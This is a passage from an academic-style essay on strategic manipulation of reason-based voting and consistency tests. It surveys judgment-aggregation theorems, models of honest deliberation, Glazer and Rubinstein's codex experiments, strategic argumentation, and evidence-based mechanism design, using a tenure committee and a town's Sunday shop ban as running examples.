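Dietrich and List separate the opportunity to manipulate from the incentive. A member has an *opportunity* if the group's answer to some question differs from the member's sincere answer, and the member could make the two match by submitting a false ballot. A rule is *non-manipulable* if nobody ever has such an opportunity. This property depends only on the rule, while incentives also depend on what people want. For example, the owner of an oil company may believe that carbon dioxide emissions warm the planet but not want a committee to say so, because the company's taxes would rise.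 The owner could have a reason to lie even under a non-manipulable rule.

### When a rule leaves no opportunity

Dietrich and List prove that a rule accepting every consistent and complete set of answers is non-manipulable exactly when it is independent and monotonic. A rule is *independent* if the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and *monotonic* if an extra yes never turns the group's yes into a no.

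In one half of the proof, independence means that member 3's answer about research cannot affect the decision on tenure, and monotonicity means that a false answer about tenure cannot bring that decision closer to her view. For the other half, suppose a rule is not independent. Then there are two sets of ballots with the same answers about tenure but different decisions on it. If we replace the ballots in the first set with those in the second, one at a time, some member's replacement must change the decision, even though that member's answer about tenure stays the same. One of that member's two ballots therefore produces a decision that matches this answer, and the other does not. Someone who sincerely held the views on the ballot that produces the unwanted decision could gain by submitting the other.

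Premise-based voting is not independent. Member 3's lie about research changes the decision, even though member 1 is still the only one who says that the candidate deserves tenure. Any filter also violates independence by design if it gives different weight to two people's identical answers about what to do because they gave different reasons, so people can manipulate it.

Conclusion-based voting is independent and monotonic, but it leaves the premises undecided. A second theorem concerns groups that want consistent answers to every question. It applies to *path-connected* agendas, in which a chain of logical links leads from each proposition that could be true or false to every other such proposition. As an example of a link, if the committee has accepted the regulations and approved the research, then approving the teaching commits it to granting tenure. If it has accepted the regulations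 and refused tenure, approving the teaching commits it to rejecting the research.

Dietrich and List prove that, on a path-connected agenda, every non-manipulable rule with complete and consistent answers is a dictatorship. They assume that members may submit any consistent views and that the group could accept or reject each open proposition. The result is the counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under an independent and monotonic rule, each proposition has a list of groups whose support is enough to get it accepted. The logical links between propositions make them all share one list. If two groups are on the list, the group of members they share is on it too, since otherwise the rule would accept contradictory propositions for some ballots. The members common to every group on the list therefore form a group on the list, and any one of them is a dictator.

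In this theorem, the regulations are one of the propositions that members vote on. If nobody may question them, the committee could instead answer yes to a question only if all three members do. In the example, this means no to teaching, no to research and no to tenure. The answers are always consistent, because everyone supports tenure exactly when everyone approves both premises. But one member can block any candidate, and the decision depends only on what the members say about tenure, not on their answers about the premises. If members may also dispute the regulations, this rule can produce inconsistent answers. The committee could reject teaching, research, tenure and the regulations, even though the regulations require it to refuse tenure to someone who lacks both qualities.

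A town that fixes in advance which reasons justify a ban could use the unanimous rule, but the residents' reasons would then have no effect on the decision. If the town also lets residents vote on which reasons justify a ban, the impossibility theorem applies.

### Members who care about reasons and members who don't

The incentive to lie depends on what members want from the vote. If member 3 is reason-oriented and does not care what happens to the candidate, premise-based voting gives her no reason to lie, because it is an ordinary majority vote on each premise. If she denied that the research is good, she would change the group's answer on research from one she agrees with to one she thinks is false, and she would gain nothing on teaching. Dietrich and List suggest that such preferences make sense if the group's reasons have consequences of their own, such as setting precedents. Among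 members with these preferences, a filter can work without checks, though they are also the least likely to defeat it.

Most committee members probably care about both the decision and the record. Suppose that refusing tenure is worth *u* to member 3 and an accurate record on research is worth *v*. If she knows that her lie will change the decision, she gains *u* − *v* by lying, so she lies if she cares more about the decision than about the record. When one premise supports several conclusions, even someone who cares equally about every question may lie. Botan and Endriss (2020), in *Majority-Strategyproofness in Judgment Aggregation*, give an example with two premises and two conclusions, in which a member who votes honestly agrees with the group on only one of the four questions. If she denies a premise she believes, she no longer agrees with the group on that question, but she does on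 two others.

At the other extreme, suppose all three members are outcome-oriented. Those who favour tenure then approve both premises, and those who oppose it reject both.

| | Vote on teaching | Vote on research |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | No |
| Result | No | No |

The candidate is refused, just as under conclusion-based voting. Dietrich and List prove that this always happens when the conclusion requires all the premises, and when any one premise is enough. If outcome-oriented members use these dominant strategies, they vote on every premise as they would on the conclusion. The two procedures then lead to the same decision, and premise-based voting loses the accuracy advantage it had with good candidates.

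The procedures still leave different records. After premise-based voting, the minutes record that the candidate is a poor teacher and a poor researcher, although two of the three members privately disagree with each criticism. A filter that outcome-oriented people can pass with a false answer can also attach reasons to the decision that the group does not believe. Anyone who later relies on those reasons, for instance as a precedent, is worse off than if the group had given none.

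### Ways around the theorem

A group can avoid the impossibility theorem by leaving some questions unanswered. Conclusion-based voting does this, and so does a rule that accepts a proposition only if a large enough majority supports it. Good teaching, good research, the regulations and a refusal of tenure cannot all hold, although any three of them can. Suppose a proposition needs the support of more than three quarters of the members. If the group accepted all four, fewer than a quarter of the members would reject each one, so at least one member would have to accept all four. No consistent person can do that, so the group's answers can never conflict in this way. In a committee of three, however, more than three quarters means everyone, so the committee in the example would accept the regulations and decide nothing about the candidate.

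Majority voting on every question also works if the members' opinions happen to show *unidimensional alignment*. This means the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every question, so its answers are consistent because that person's are. The tenure committee cannot line up this way. Member 1 would have to stand between the other two to fit the votes on teaching and research, but Member 1 is the only one in favour of tenure, so that vote would have a no on each side of the yes. Some deliberative democrats hope that discussion produces this alignment by helping people see a problem in the same terms. A group cannot guarantee that it will, and can check whether it has only by asking people for their views, which they may misreport.

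Computer scientists have asked whether manipulation might be too hard to work out. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2012) studies members who want the group to match their own answers on as many questions as possible. It shows that deciding whether such a member can manipulate premise-based voting is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. In the proof, a member can gain only by finding answers to the premises that make a given logical formula true, and the formula can be arbitrarily complicated. This is a worst-case result, and real committees seldom face such complicated formulas. A member who only wants to stop the candidate doesn't need to solve this problem, because rejecting every premise is always the best strategy.

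Not knowing other people's views does little to prevent manipulation either. In *Manipulating the Manipulators*, Terzopoulou (2017) considered very careful people, who lie only if the lie might help and cannot make things worse in any situation they consider possible. Even they can manipulate premise-based voting, however little they know, if they care only about the conclusion. The results were better for people who also care somewhat about the premises. Suppose member 3 mainly wants to refuse tenure but would also like the minutes to be accurate. If she doesn't know how the others will vote on teaching, the candidate may fail on teaching without her help, in which case her lie about research would only put a false criticism on record. A very careful person would therefore stay honest, but someone willing to risk a slightly inaccurate record for a good chance of stopping the candidate would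 lie.

A group could also settle for protection against some lies. Dokow and Falik (2018), in *Models of Manipulation on Aggregation of Binary Evaluations*, distinguish lies that bring the group closer to a person's view on at least one question, lies that increase the total number of questions on which they agree, and lies that gain agreement on some questions without losing it on any. Requiring immunity to the first kind leads back to impossibility results. For any set of permissible opinions, though, some non-dictatorial rules resist both of the other two. These rules are still inadequate for a filter because they offer no protection against an outcome-oriented person, who is happy to lose on the premises in order to win on the conclusion.

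Botan and Endriss propose a different compromise, *majority-strategyproofness*. A rule has this property if nobody can gain by lying when a majority vote on each question would give consistent answers, on either the honest ballots or the ballots that include the lie. The Kemeny rule, which chooses the consistent set of answers that matches the most individual answers across all members and questions, has this property. So does the Slater rule, which overrides as few majorities as possible. The Dodgson rule, which looks for the smallest changes to individual ballots that would make the majority consistent, lacks it because a member can sometimes gain by lying even when the honest majority is already consistent.

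The proof assumes that people care equally about every question, and the tenure committee shows that a member who doesn't can gain by lying. If everyone is honest, the Kemeny rule gives a three-way tie, because each member's own set of answers matches five of the nine answers in the table. One of the tied results grants tenure. If member 3 falsely says that the research is poor, the majority approves the teaching, rejects the research and refuses tenure. These answers are consistent, so the Kemeny rule adopts them. If she cares equally about all three questions, she gains nothing, since she agrees with only one of the group's answers. If she cares only about tenure, she gains because the committee is now certain to refuse it.

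Botan and Endriss also point out that majority-strategyproof rules allow a check after the vote. If the majority's answers are consistent, nobody can have profitably changed the result by lying. The check can fail when members are outcome-oriented, and in this example the result that member 3 got by lying would pass.

### Talking before the vote

Committees usually talk before they vote, and members may know things that others don't. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) examines when members will share this information honestly. In its example, three jurors must decide whether to convict a defendant who is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each juror privately sees a clue that points the right way with probability *p*, which is more than one half. A lenient juror wants to convict only if all three clues point to guilt, while a strict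 juror wants to convict if at least one does. Each juror is lenient with probability *q*, and nobody knows the others' types. The jurors first report their clues in a straw poll and then vote.

Suppose that conviction requires a unanimous vote and the other jurors report truthfully. A strict juror whose clue points to innocence should lie. Her report can change the verdict only if both other clues point to guilt and at least one of the other jurors is lenient. In that case she wants a conviction, and a false report of guilt secures it. If she instead concludes from the others' reports that the defendant is innocent, she can still block a conviction with her own vote, so she loses nothing by lying.

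Under majority rule the same lie is risky, because she can no longer block a conviction alone. It helps her if both other jurors are lenient and have clues that point to guilt, which has probability *q*²*p*(1 − *p*). It harms her if both are strict and have clues that point to innocence, because her false report would persuade them to convict someone she would acquit. This has probability (1 − *q*)²(*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³). The gain and the loss are the same size in the model, so she tells the truth if

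((1 − *q*)/*q*)² ≥ *p*(1 − *p*) / (*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³).

A lenient juror whose clue points to guilt faces the same calculation in reverse. If the clues are right 80% of the time, both kinds of juror will be honest as long as *q* is between about 36% and 64%. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the range shrinks to between about 48% and 52%. The range is wider when clues are more accurate because a juror's own clue is then better evidence of what the others have seen.

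Austen-Smith and Feddersen also prove more generally that under unanimity rule, full honesty in debate is possible only if everyone knows that all members would always agree if they had the same information. Majority rule can support honesty without such agreement, but only if members are unsure of each other's leanings. If the jurors all knew that one of them was strict and the other two lenient, the strict juror would have a reason to lie under either rule.

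This is a problem for justification filters, which ask people to reveal their motives. Austen-Smith and Feddersen conclude that requiring people to declare their biases before they speak conflicts with getting them to share what they know. If the town's officials learned who wanted the Sunday ban for religious reasons and announced it before a debate about shop workers' hours, residents would know whom they needed to mislead, and the officials might learn fewer of the facts.

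Uncertainty makes honesty possible but does not ensure it. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to ignore the straw poll, since nobody then has a reason to answer it truthfully. The conditions for honesty are also demanding. *In Defense of Exclusionary Deliberation* (2007) finds that, when people may differ in both beliefs and values, truthful equilibria exist only if people of every preference type are optimistic that most of the group shares their preferences. Supporters and opponents of a ban can both be optimistic only if each side treats its own view as a sign of what others think. Odora's *Deliberation and Voting* models elections in which voters' interests partly conflict, and shows that truthful communication is not an equilibrium under any voting rule once the electorate is large enough. These results suggest that honest debate is easier to sustain in a small group, such as a committee,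 than in a large electorate.

### Whether discussion makes people care about reasons

Deliberative democrats can reply that all these models treat what people want as fixed, while discussion may change it. Many deliberative democrats think a legitimate public reason must appeal to the common good and not to the speaker's own interests. People who have to argue in those terms may come to care whether the arguments are sound. Goodin similarly wrote that people hold back selfish preferences in collective decisions. If this is right, discussion makes outcome-oriented people reason-oriented, and premise-based voting becomes strategy-proof among them.

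Precedent gives people a more self-interested reason to care which reasons the group accepts. If member 3 persuades the committee that a good publication record is poor, she may regret it next year when a candidate she supports has a similar record. This incentive is strongest in groups that meet often and feel bound by what they said before, and weaker in a single referendum, where nobody has to apply the reasons again.

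Economists more often assume that people are outcome-oriented, and Dietrich and List treat the matter as an empirical question. Ballots are better evidence than what people say in meetings, because an outcome-oriented person also has good reason to sound public-spirited. In a case like the tenure decision, outcome-oriented members should approve every premise or reject them all, while reason-oriented members should often split their votes, as members 2 and 3 would if they were honest. But someone may sincerely think that a candidate is bad at everything, so a researcher also needs to know what the voters believe.

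An experimenter could test whether discussion makes people reason-oriented by giving each participant private evidence about the premises and a stake in the conclusion. Some groups, chosen at random, would discuss the case before voting, and the experimenter would count how often people in each group denied a premise that their own evidence supported. The count should leave out premises on which a participant had heard good evidence to the contrary, since discussion can also change people's minds honestly. The experimenter could also have some groups vote on the premises and others on the conclusion. If discussion makes people reason-oriented, the two procedures should still produce different decisions in cases like the tenure committee's, but if people remain outcome-oriented and understand the rules, the decisions should be the same.

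## How people can pass a test of consistent reasoning

If officials publish a list of acceptable reasons, someone who cares only about the outcome can pick one. A test of consistency looks harder to cheat, because people aren't told which reasons to give and every part of an invented story has to fit the rest. Suppose the town's officials drop their objection to religious reasons and accept any want, as long as the person's reported reasons for it don't contradict each other or the person's other stated views.

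### One commitment, four ways through

Sam wants the shops closed on Sundays because his religion forbids trading that day. Last year another congregation asked the town to close the shops on Saturdays, and Sam objected because he thinks a town should never impose a religion's rules on people outside it. If he reports both reasons, the officials will find a contradiction and discount his preference.

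He can give Ruth's reason instead of his real one and say that shop workers need a day off. This reason fits his principle because a labour law is not a religious rule. But it is a lie, and he may have to defend it later.

He can also give his real reason and leave out the principle. Everything on his form is then true, so believers who refuse to lie may be willing to do this. The officials will notice the conflict only if they ask about other religions or remember last year's meeting.

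A third option is to qualify the principle. Sam writes that a town should never impose a religious rule on outsiders unless the rule has long been part of the town's common life. The principle now allows Sunday closing but not Saturday closing. This method works whenever a general principle conflicts with what someone wants, because they can always add an exception for a class of cases that includes it. The officials can insist that exceptions be general, but Sam's already is, since it doesn't mention Sunday. They can't forbid exceptions altogether, because honest people also refine their principles. Someone who believes that killing is always wrong may add an exception for self-defence after thinking about a hard case.

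Finally, Sam can restate his commitment as a terminal desire, saying that he wants quiet Sundays for their own sake. He no longer mentions religion, so his report cannot conflict with his principle about religious rules. His original commitment rested on the belief that God forbids Sunday trading, and the officials could have asked how that belief fitted with his others. A desire is neither true nor false, so they have much less to examine. Sam may not even be lying, since he could have come to love quiet Sundays through years of observance.

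### Why officials can't reject every unsupported want

The officials might refuse any want that comes without a reason, but a chain of reasons must end somewhere, loop back on itself or go on forever. Nobody can give infinitely many reasons, and reasons in a loop support only each other. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume described a man who exercises for his health and wants health because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, the man has no further reason to give.

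Ruth is in the same position. She wants shop workers to have a day off because exhaustion makes them miserable, and she wants them not to be miserable for its own sake. Suppose a filter counts a want only if it rests on another want that counts. The last want in Ruth's chain rests on no other, so it doesn't count. Neither does the want that rests on it, and so on up to her wanting the ban. The filter would reject everybody for the same reason.

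The officials could require chains of reasons to end in approved ones, such as health or relief from pain. But they would again be publishing a list, and Sam could say that quiet Sundays help him sleep. They could instead ask whether a quiet Tuesday would do as well. If Sam says no and can't explain why, his desire looks strangely specific. But ordinary desires can be just as specific, such as wanting to be buried beside one's parents rather than in an equally pleasant cemetery nearby.

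Sam's terminal desire for quiet has a disadvantage outside the filter. It gives nobody else a reason to agree with him, whereas Ruth's argument might persuade undecided neighbours.

### Conditions that tell people how to lie

The strategy-proofness arguments assumed that people can always find the most useful false report. In *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2012) study people who have trouble finding it. They begin with a visitor to a full bar in Tel Aviv. The hostess explained that she could now admit only people who were meeting a friend inside, so the visitor claimed to have one there. Without her explanation, the visitor would not have known which lie to tell.

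In the model, a speaker answers several yes-or-no questions about themselves. A listener cannot check the answers but wants to accept only speakers whose true answers belong to a certain set. The listener first publishes a *codex*, a list of conditions that the answers must meet. Under each condition, a person must give a particular answer to one question if they give certain answers to others. The model excludes conditions without an "if", like the hostess's, because everyone could see from them what to say. It also excludes conditions that would require the same person to give conflicting answers.

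The speaker then follows a simple procedure:

1. Check whether the true answers meet every condition. If they do, give them.
2. If they don't, find a condition that they break. Change the answer that this condition says is wrong, and check whether the new set of answers passes.
3. If it fails, go back to the true answers and try another broken condition. If nothing works, tell the truth and accept rejection.

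The formal version also lets the speaker change several answers at once when different conditions call for the changes.

One of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples is a test of consistency. A search committee wants candidates whose preferences among three plans, *a*, *b* and *c*, form a proper ranking and do not go round in a circle. It asks each candidate to compare the plans in pairs and publishes four conditions:

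1. If you prefer *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, you must prefer *a* to *c*.
2. If you prefer *b* to *a* and *c* to *b*, you must prefer *c* to *a*.
3. If you prefer *a* to both *b* and *c*, you must prefer *c* to *b*.
4. If you prefer *c* to both *a* and *b*, you must prefer *a* to *b*.

These conditions accept the four of the six possible rankings that do not put *b* in the middle. Alice ranks the plans *a*, *c*, *b* and passes by telling the truth. Bob ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*, which breaks condition 3. That condition requires him to put *c* above *b*, and when he does, he passes with Alice's ranking. Carol prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, which breaks only condition 1. That condition requires her to say that she prefers *a* to *c*. Her answers then match Bob's true ranking, which breaks condition 3, so she fails.

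Every candidate with a proper ranking can pass the test, and nobody with circular preferences can. Bob has a proper ranking but has to lie to pass. The committee can't let him pass honestly by accepting his true ranking, because Carol's lie would then succeed too. The revelation principle therefore fails in this model, because changing the conditions for passing also changes which lies people can find.

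A codex's wording matters even when another codex accepts the same answers. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, the listener wants to accept people who have the same attitude to three scenarios. Suppose the officials ask three separate questions about whether the town may close shops for a religious day of rest, one each for Sunday, Saturday and Friday. A consistent resident gives the same answer to all three. Sam's true answers are yes for Sunday and no for Saturday and Friday.

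If the officials say that the second and third answers must match the first, Sam changes both and passes, and so would anyone else. If they say that the second answer must match the first and the third must match the second, he changes only his second answer. He then has yes, yes, no, and fails. But four of the six inconsistent patterns can still pass under this wording.

A third version of the test stops people with any of the six inconsistent patterns from passing. The officials arrange the questions in a circle and say that whenever one answer differs from the next, the answer after those two must match the second. Sam's pattern leads him to yes, yes, no, which fails. Someone whose true answers are yes, yes, no is led to no, yes, no, which also fails. Each inconsistent pattern leads to another in this way, until the last leads back to Sam's. Glazer and Rubinstein call this a "circle of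 lies".

### Which people a codex can stop

Two sets of answers are neighbours if they differ on one question. Drawing a line between any two neighbours that the listener wants to reject groups the rejected sets into one or more clusters. Glazer and Rubinstein show that the listener can admit everyone who deserves it, without anybody lying, if and only if every cluster contains a closed loop. The conditions then lead each undeserving speaker to another rejected set of answers, as in the circle of lies.

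If a cluster has no loop, the listener may still succeed by making some deserving people lie. This requires an undeserving set *r* with a deserving neighbour *s*, which has another deserving neighbour *t*. The conditions lead speakers whose true set is *r* to claim *s*, which fails the conditions, and lead those whose true set is *s* to claim *t*. In the committee's test, Carol, Bob and Alice have the preferences *r*, *s* and *t* respectively.

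Some goals are impossible to achieve with any codex. Suppose a committee wants to admit everyone who thinks exactly one of three solutions is suitable, and no one else. Someone who thinks none is suitable can produce a deserving set of answers by changing any one answer, and no two deserving sets differ by only one answer. Any codex must therefore admit an undeserving person or reject a deserving one.

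Truthful sorting is always possible when there are at least three questions and the number of sets of answers that deserve acceptance is less than the number of questions. It is also possible if the questionnaire includes two irrelevant questions. The four combinations of answers to those questions form a loop around every undeserving set, so the officials could use them to confuse people like Sam.

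All of this depends on the speaker giving up easily. If Carol treated her failed lie as a new starting point, she would use condition 3 to reach Alice's ranking and pass. When speakers keep revising their lies this way, the listener can succeed only where truthful sorting was already possible. A speaker who tries all eight combinations of three answers will always find one that passes. Glazer and Rubinstein model people who are short of time and have no expert advice, so coaching undermines the model.

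### How well people find a passing lie

Glazer and Rubinstein tested the idea online with people from more than 30 countries who had taken a course in game theory. Participants first said whether they usually went to bed before or after midnight, whether they preferred cheesecake or chocolate cake, and whether they were born on an odd or even day of the month. They then saw six conditions for entering a lottery with a $100 prize. One condition was that anyone who went to bed before midnight and preferred chocolate cake must have been born on an even day. Glazer and Rubinstein told them to assume that they badly wanted to enter and that the organisers could not check their answers.

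The experiment used three codexes. Each accepted two of the eight possible sets of answers, and the third was designed to stop anyone whose true answers failed from passing. The table shows how many people in each group gave answers that passed.

| | True answers pass | Conditions lead to a passing lie | Conditions lead only to failing lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex 1 | 80% of 104 | 54% of 180 | 36% of 261 |
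| Codex 2 | 88% of 52 | 63% of 123 | 45% of 65 |
| Codex 3 | 81% of 26 | No such group | 34% of 100 |

People's true answers clearly affected their chances of passing, as the model predicts. Under the first codex, 97 people found a passing lie when the conditions led to one, and 68% of them chose the lie that the conditions suggested. Successful participants took a median of 125 seconds if the truth passed, 157 seconds if the conditions led to a passing lie, and 317 seconds if they did not. Some people evidently kept searching after the model's speaker would have stopped.

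Even the third codex was a poor filter, though. It admitted about 21 of the 26 people it was meant to admit and 34 of the 100 it was meant to stop, so most of those who passed were undeserving. Random answers would have passed 25% of the time. The stakes were also low, and someone who wanted a law changed would probably spend more than five minutes on the form.

Some participants may also have been unwilling to lie. Under the first codex, 251 people whose true answers failed did not find a set of answers that passed, and 56% of them gave their true answers again. The experiment cannot show how many of them were unable to find a passing set and how many preferred to be honest.

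### Knowing what to leave out

Officials could replace the form with a debate, where each new statement gives Sam's opponents another chance to find a contradiction. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2013) repeats an example in which investigators find a murder suspect's identity card near the scene. The suspect says that someone had stolen it, then claims to have been at a certain facility at the time of the murder. But the facility admits nobody without an identity card, so the second answer contradicts the first.

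Computer scientists study such exchanges with *argumentation frameworks*, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. A framework lists arguments and shows which ones attack which others. Under its most cautious standard, the *grounded* semantics, a judge accepts every argument that nothing attacks and rejects every argument that those attack. The judge then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats the process until nothing changes.

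Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé (2009), in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, show that withholding an argument can pay. Their example has four arguments in a chain, which could arise in the town's debate as follows:

- Sam argues that shop workers need the ban to get a day off.
- Omar, a shopkeeper, replies that the law already gives them one.
- Ruth replies that this law does not cover part-time staff.
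- Sam knows that the council extended the law to part-time staff last month.

If Sam mentions the extension, he defeats Ruth's argument, and Omar's argument then defeats Sam's. If Sam doesn't mention it, Ruth's argument defeats Omar's, and Sam wins. He has said nothing he knows to be untrue about the council's law, but the officials reach the wrong conclusion.

Rahwan and colleagues assume that each person has one *focal argument*, which they want the judge to accept. They first suppose that people can hide arguments but cannot invent them, perhaps because a court punishes perjury. Full disclosure is then a dominant strategy for everyone if nobody holds an argument that attacks their own focal argument, either directly or through a chain with an odd number of attacks. Sam's knowledge of the extension attacks his focal argument through a chain of three attacks, so the condition fails.

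The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If Sam had a separate, unanswerable reply to Omar, he would lose nothing by mentioning the extension.

When people can also invent arguments, Rahwan and colleagues' guarantee of honesty has the further condition that no argument a person lacks may defend that person's focal argument, either directly or through a chain of other arguments. A justification filter can hardly meet this condition, because Sam's problem begins with a reason that would help him but that he doesn't really hold.

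Working out what to say can be difficult. Governatori and colleagues give an example in which a speaker can prove her point directly or through an intermediate claim. She wins if she gives only the direct proof, but if she gives both, her opponent can use the intermediate claim against her. In another example, she loses with the direct proof alone but wins by adding a rebuttal. They prove that choosing what to argue is NP-complete, even when it is easy to check what follows from a set of arguments.

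Maher (2020), in *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation*, finds that when people take turns in a debate and can add arguments later, a move with more arguments than it needs to succeed is never better than the same move without the extras. Withholding information is therefore a normal part of good strategy, so officials cannot treat it as a sign of a bad motive.

Some computer scientists hope that people will cheat less in debates if working out how to cheat is computationally hard. Maher's *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation* shows that these debates resist spying and collusion in roughly the way that some voting rules resist manipulation. But NP-completeness only describes how hard the hardest cases are. Someone with a dozen arguments has only 4,096 combinations to consider, though they must still guess how opponents will reply. The difficulty also affects honest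 people, who can lose a good case by mentioning the wrong thing.

Manipulation can be milder when a group judges the arguments together. *Pareto Optimality and Strategy Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation* (Awad, Caminada and colleagues, 2016) studied three ways to combine people's verdicts on which arguments to accept. Under all three, people could gain by lying for most of the preferences considered, but under the most cautious method, a lie that helped the liar never hurt the other members. The result assumes that people want the group's verdicts to be close to their own, so it has little bearing on outcome-oriented people like Sam.

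### When false reasons moderate their users

The political theorist Jon Elster argues that false reasons can also do some good. In *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation* (Elster, 2005), a French translation of a 1995 chapter, he deliberately assumes that people are rational and entirely self-interested. When such people have to argue in public, they look for an *impartial equivalent* of their interest, a principle that would justify roughly what they want.

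People who use a principle to justify a self-interested demand usually do best with one that fits their interests imperfectly, because others become suspicious of a principle that suits the speaker too well. Rich people who ask for a tax cut only for the rich may say that everyone will benefit eventually, but few will believe them. They may do better by arguing for a tax cut for some of the rich and some of the less well off, which gives them less than they wanted and gives other people something. Elster thinks that arguing therefore tends to produce fairer decisions than open bargaining, and calls this effect the civilizing force of hypocrisy.

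In *Alchemies of the Mind* (1997), Elster adds a *consistency constraint*. People who have used a principle when it suited them are worse off if others see them abandon it when it doesn't. They therefore act differently than they would have if they had been open about their motives.

Suppose Sam wins the Sunday ban by talking about tired shop workers. Omar then asks for an exemption for shops where the owner works alone. Sam's religion forbids that trade too, but his stated reason gives him no grounds to oppose the exemption. If he opposes it anyway, his neighbours will start to doubt that he ever cared about the workers. With the exemption, the ban may be close to the one Ruth wanted.

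As with the tenure committee's precedents, the restraint depends on later cases. Suppose the ban is worth *b* to him and he expects *k* later cases in which the workers' argument goes against him. In each case he loses *c* if his neighbours hold him to the argument, which they do with probability *q*. He gains from the false reason only if *b* > *kqc*. If *b* is 10, *c* is 4 and *q* is one half, a single later case carries an expected loss of 2 and won't deter him. With six such cases the expected loss is 12, and he would do better to give another reason or none. Consistency restrains him only if similar cases recur, people remember what he said, and the reason has implications he dislikes.

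Elster's historical evidence comes partly from the Federal Convention of 1787, where delegates drafted the United States Constitution. Some tried to make it favour the original states, but impartial arguments for giving new states equal influence prevailed. This is only one case, and Elster describes his wider claims as speculative. He also points out that pretending to be impartial works only if some people really are, because nobody would gain by citing a principle if everyone knew that all principles were a cover for self-interest.

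A test of consistent reasoning is a weak restraint when people have many principles to choose from. Elster estimated that wage bargaining has well over a hundred plausible norms of fairness, so almost any group can find one that supports its claim. A principle that only roughly matches a group's aim can also do serious harm. In the 1920s, Yale University wanted to admit fewer Jewish students without announcing a quota. It adopted a policy of geographic diversity, which reduced admissions from New York, where many Jewish applicants lived. The policy could help a Jewish applicant from Milwaukee, which made it easier to defend as impartial.

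Elster also notes that people need consistency to deceive others but not to persuade them. An undecided neighbour may find the argument about shop workers convincing while knowing that Sam doesn't care about them. In that case, Sam loses little by dropping the argument next year.

The four ways of passing a consistency test also differ in how much they commit him to. If he adopts Ruth's reason, people may demand that he protect workers in other ways too. A qualified principle commits him to less, because he can shape the exception to avoid awkward cases. If he says he wants quiet Sundays for their own sake, he commits himself to almost nothing, so officials who accept that reason lose most of the moderating effect that Elster describes.

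Holding people to their words also has drawbacks. James Madison, a delegate to the Federal Convention, later defended its secrecy by arguing that members who had committed themselves publicly would have felt bound to keep their positions after changing their minds. In the French Constituent Assembly of 1789 to 1791, which debated in public, speakers tried to outdo one another and became trapped in positions they had first taken for tactical reasons. Secrecy prevented this at the Convention, but it also meant that delegates did not need to sound impartial. The southern delegates made little effort to defend slavery as morally acceptable and simply threatened to leave the Union. Elster suspects that these delegates might have had to be less blunt in a public debate.

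## Checking reasons and paying for honesty

A consistency test lets people make any claims that fit together. Officials may do better if some residents cannot make certain false claims, or if residents can lose money by making a false claim.

### When some lies are impossible

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied decisions in which what a person can claim depends on their true type. *M*(*t*) is the set of types that someone of type *t* can claim to be. It always includes *t*, because people can tell the truth, but may leave out other types. The argument about Ruth and Sam assumed that everyone could claim anything.

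Suppose the officials count support for the Sunday ban only from people who have worked in a shop, in the hope that these people care about shop workers.

| | What they can claim |
|---|---|
| Sam, who never worked in a shop | Never did, or used to |
| Petra, who used to work in one | Used to, or still does |
| Nora, who works in one now | Still does |

The old staff records are gone, so Sam can pretend to be a former shop worker, but he knows too little about the job to pass as a current one. Petra still knows enough to pass as a current worker. Everyone sees Nora behind the counter, so she can only tell the truth.

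The officials want to count Petra and Nora but not Sam. If they count only people who claim to work in a shop now, Petra will make that claim and Sam can't. The officials then count exactly the people they wanted, but Petra has to lie, as Bob did in the search committee's test. The revelation principle fails here because no rule gets the same result from honest reports. Such a rule would have to count anyone who claims to be a former worker, and Sam would then make that claim.

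The revelation principle holds again under the *nested range condition*, which says that if *t* can claim to be *t′*, and *t′* can claim to be *t″*, then *t* can claim to be *t″*. The earlier proof then works with a direct rule that gives a report of *t′* the same outcome that type's best claim, *m*(*t′*), had under the old rule. By the condition, anyone who can report *t′* under the new rule could already have claimed *m*(*t′*) under the old one, and had nothing to gain from it. Honesty is therefore their best choice under the new rule.

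The nested range condition fails in the example because Sam can pass as Petra and Petra can pass as Nora, but Sam can't pass as Nora. If he could, the condition would hold, and no rule could count Petra without counting him. The condition makes a filter easier to analyse, but not more effective.

### What documents prove

Economists usually model the limits on lying as hard evidence. *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design* (Bull and Watson, 2002) gives the example of an archaeologist who may have found a rare coin. He can show the coin to a court only if he has it, but he can also hide it, and no court can search every possible hiding place. Hard evidence therefore lets people prove favourable facts without forcing them to reveal unfavourable ones.

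Bull and Watson argue that the nested range condition, or its equivalent for evidence, is common in practice, because people can usually present everything they have. If Sam can present Petra's complete file, he has every document she has, so he can also present whatever she might use to pass as someone else. The condition can fail if, for example, a hearing allows each person only one document. The officials may then need to take private statements, reply privately to each person, and only then look at the evidence.

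People without documents may still be honest. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, describe a planner who treats each person as the average of everyone with the same evidence. Suppose that 20 of the 35 supporters with acceptable reasons can prove them. The officials can't tell the other 15 from the 25 believers, so they give each of these 40 people a weight of 15/40, or 0.375. The filtered count is 20 + 40 × 0.375 = 35, as it would be if everyone were honest. But the officials need to know in advance how many believers there are, and if Ruth has no documents, her vote counts for no more than Sam's.

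The officials could promise Sam a reward for admitting his real reason. Ben-Porath and colleagues show why such promises don't help in the class of problems they study, in which the planner gains nothing by committing to a rule in advance. To get the admission, the officials would have to treat Sam better than if he had kept quiet, but they want the admission so they can give his vote less weight.

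### What could prove a motive

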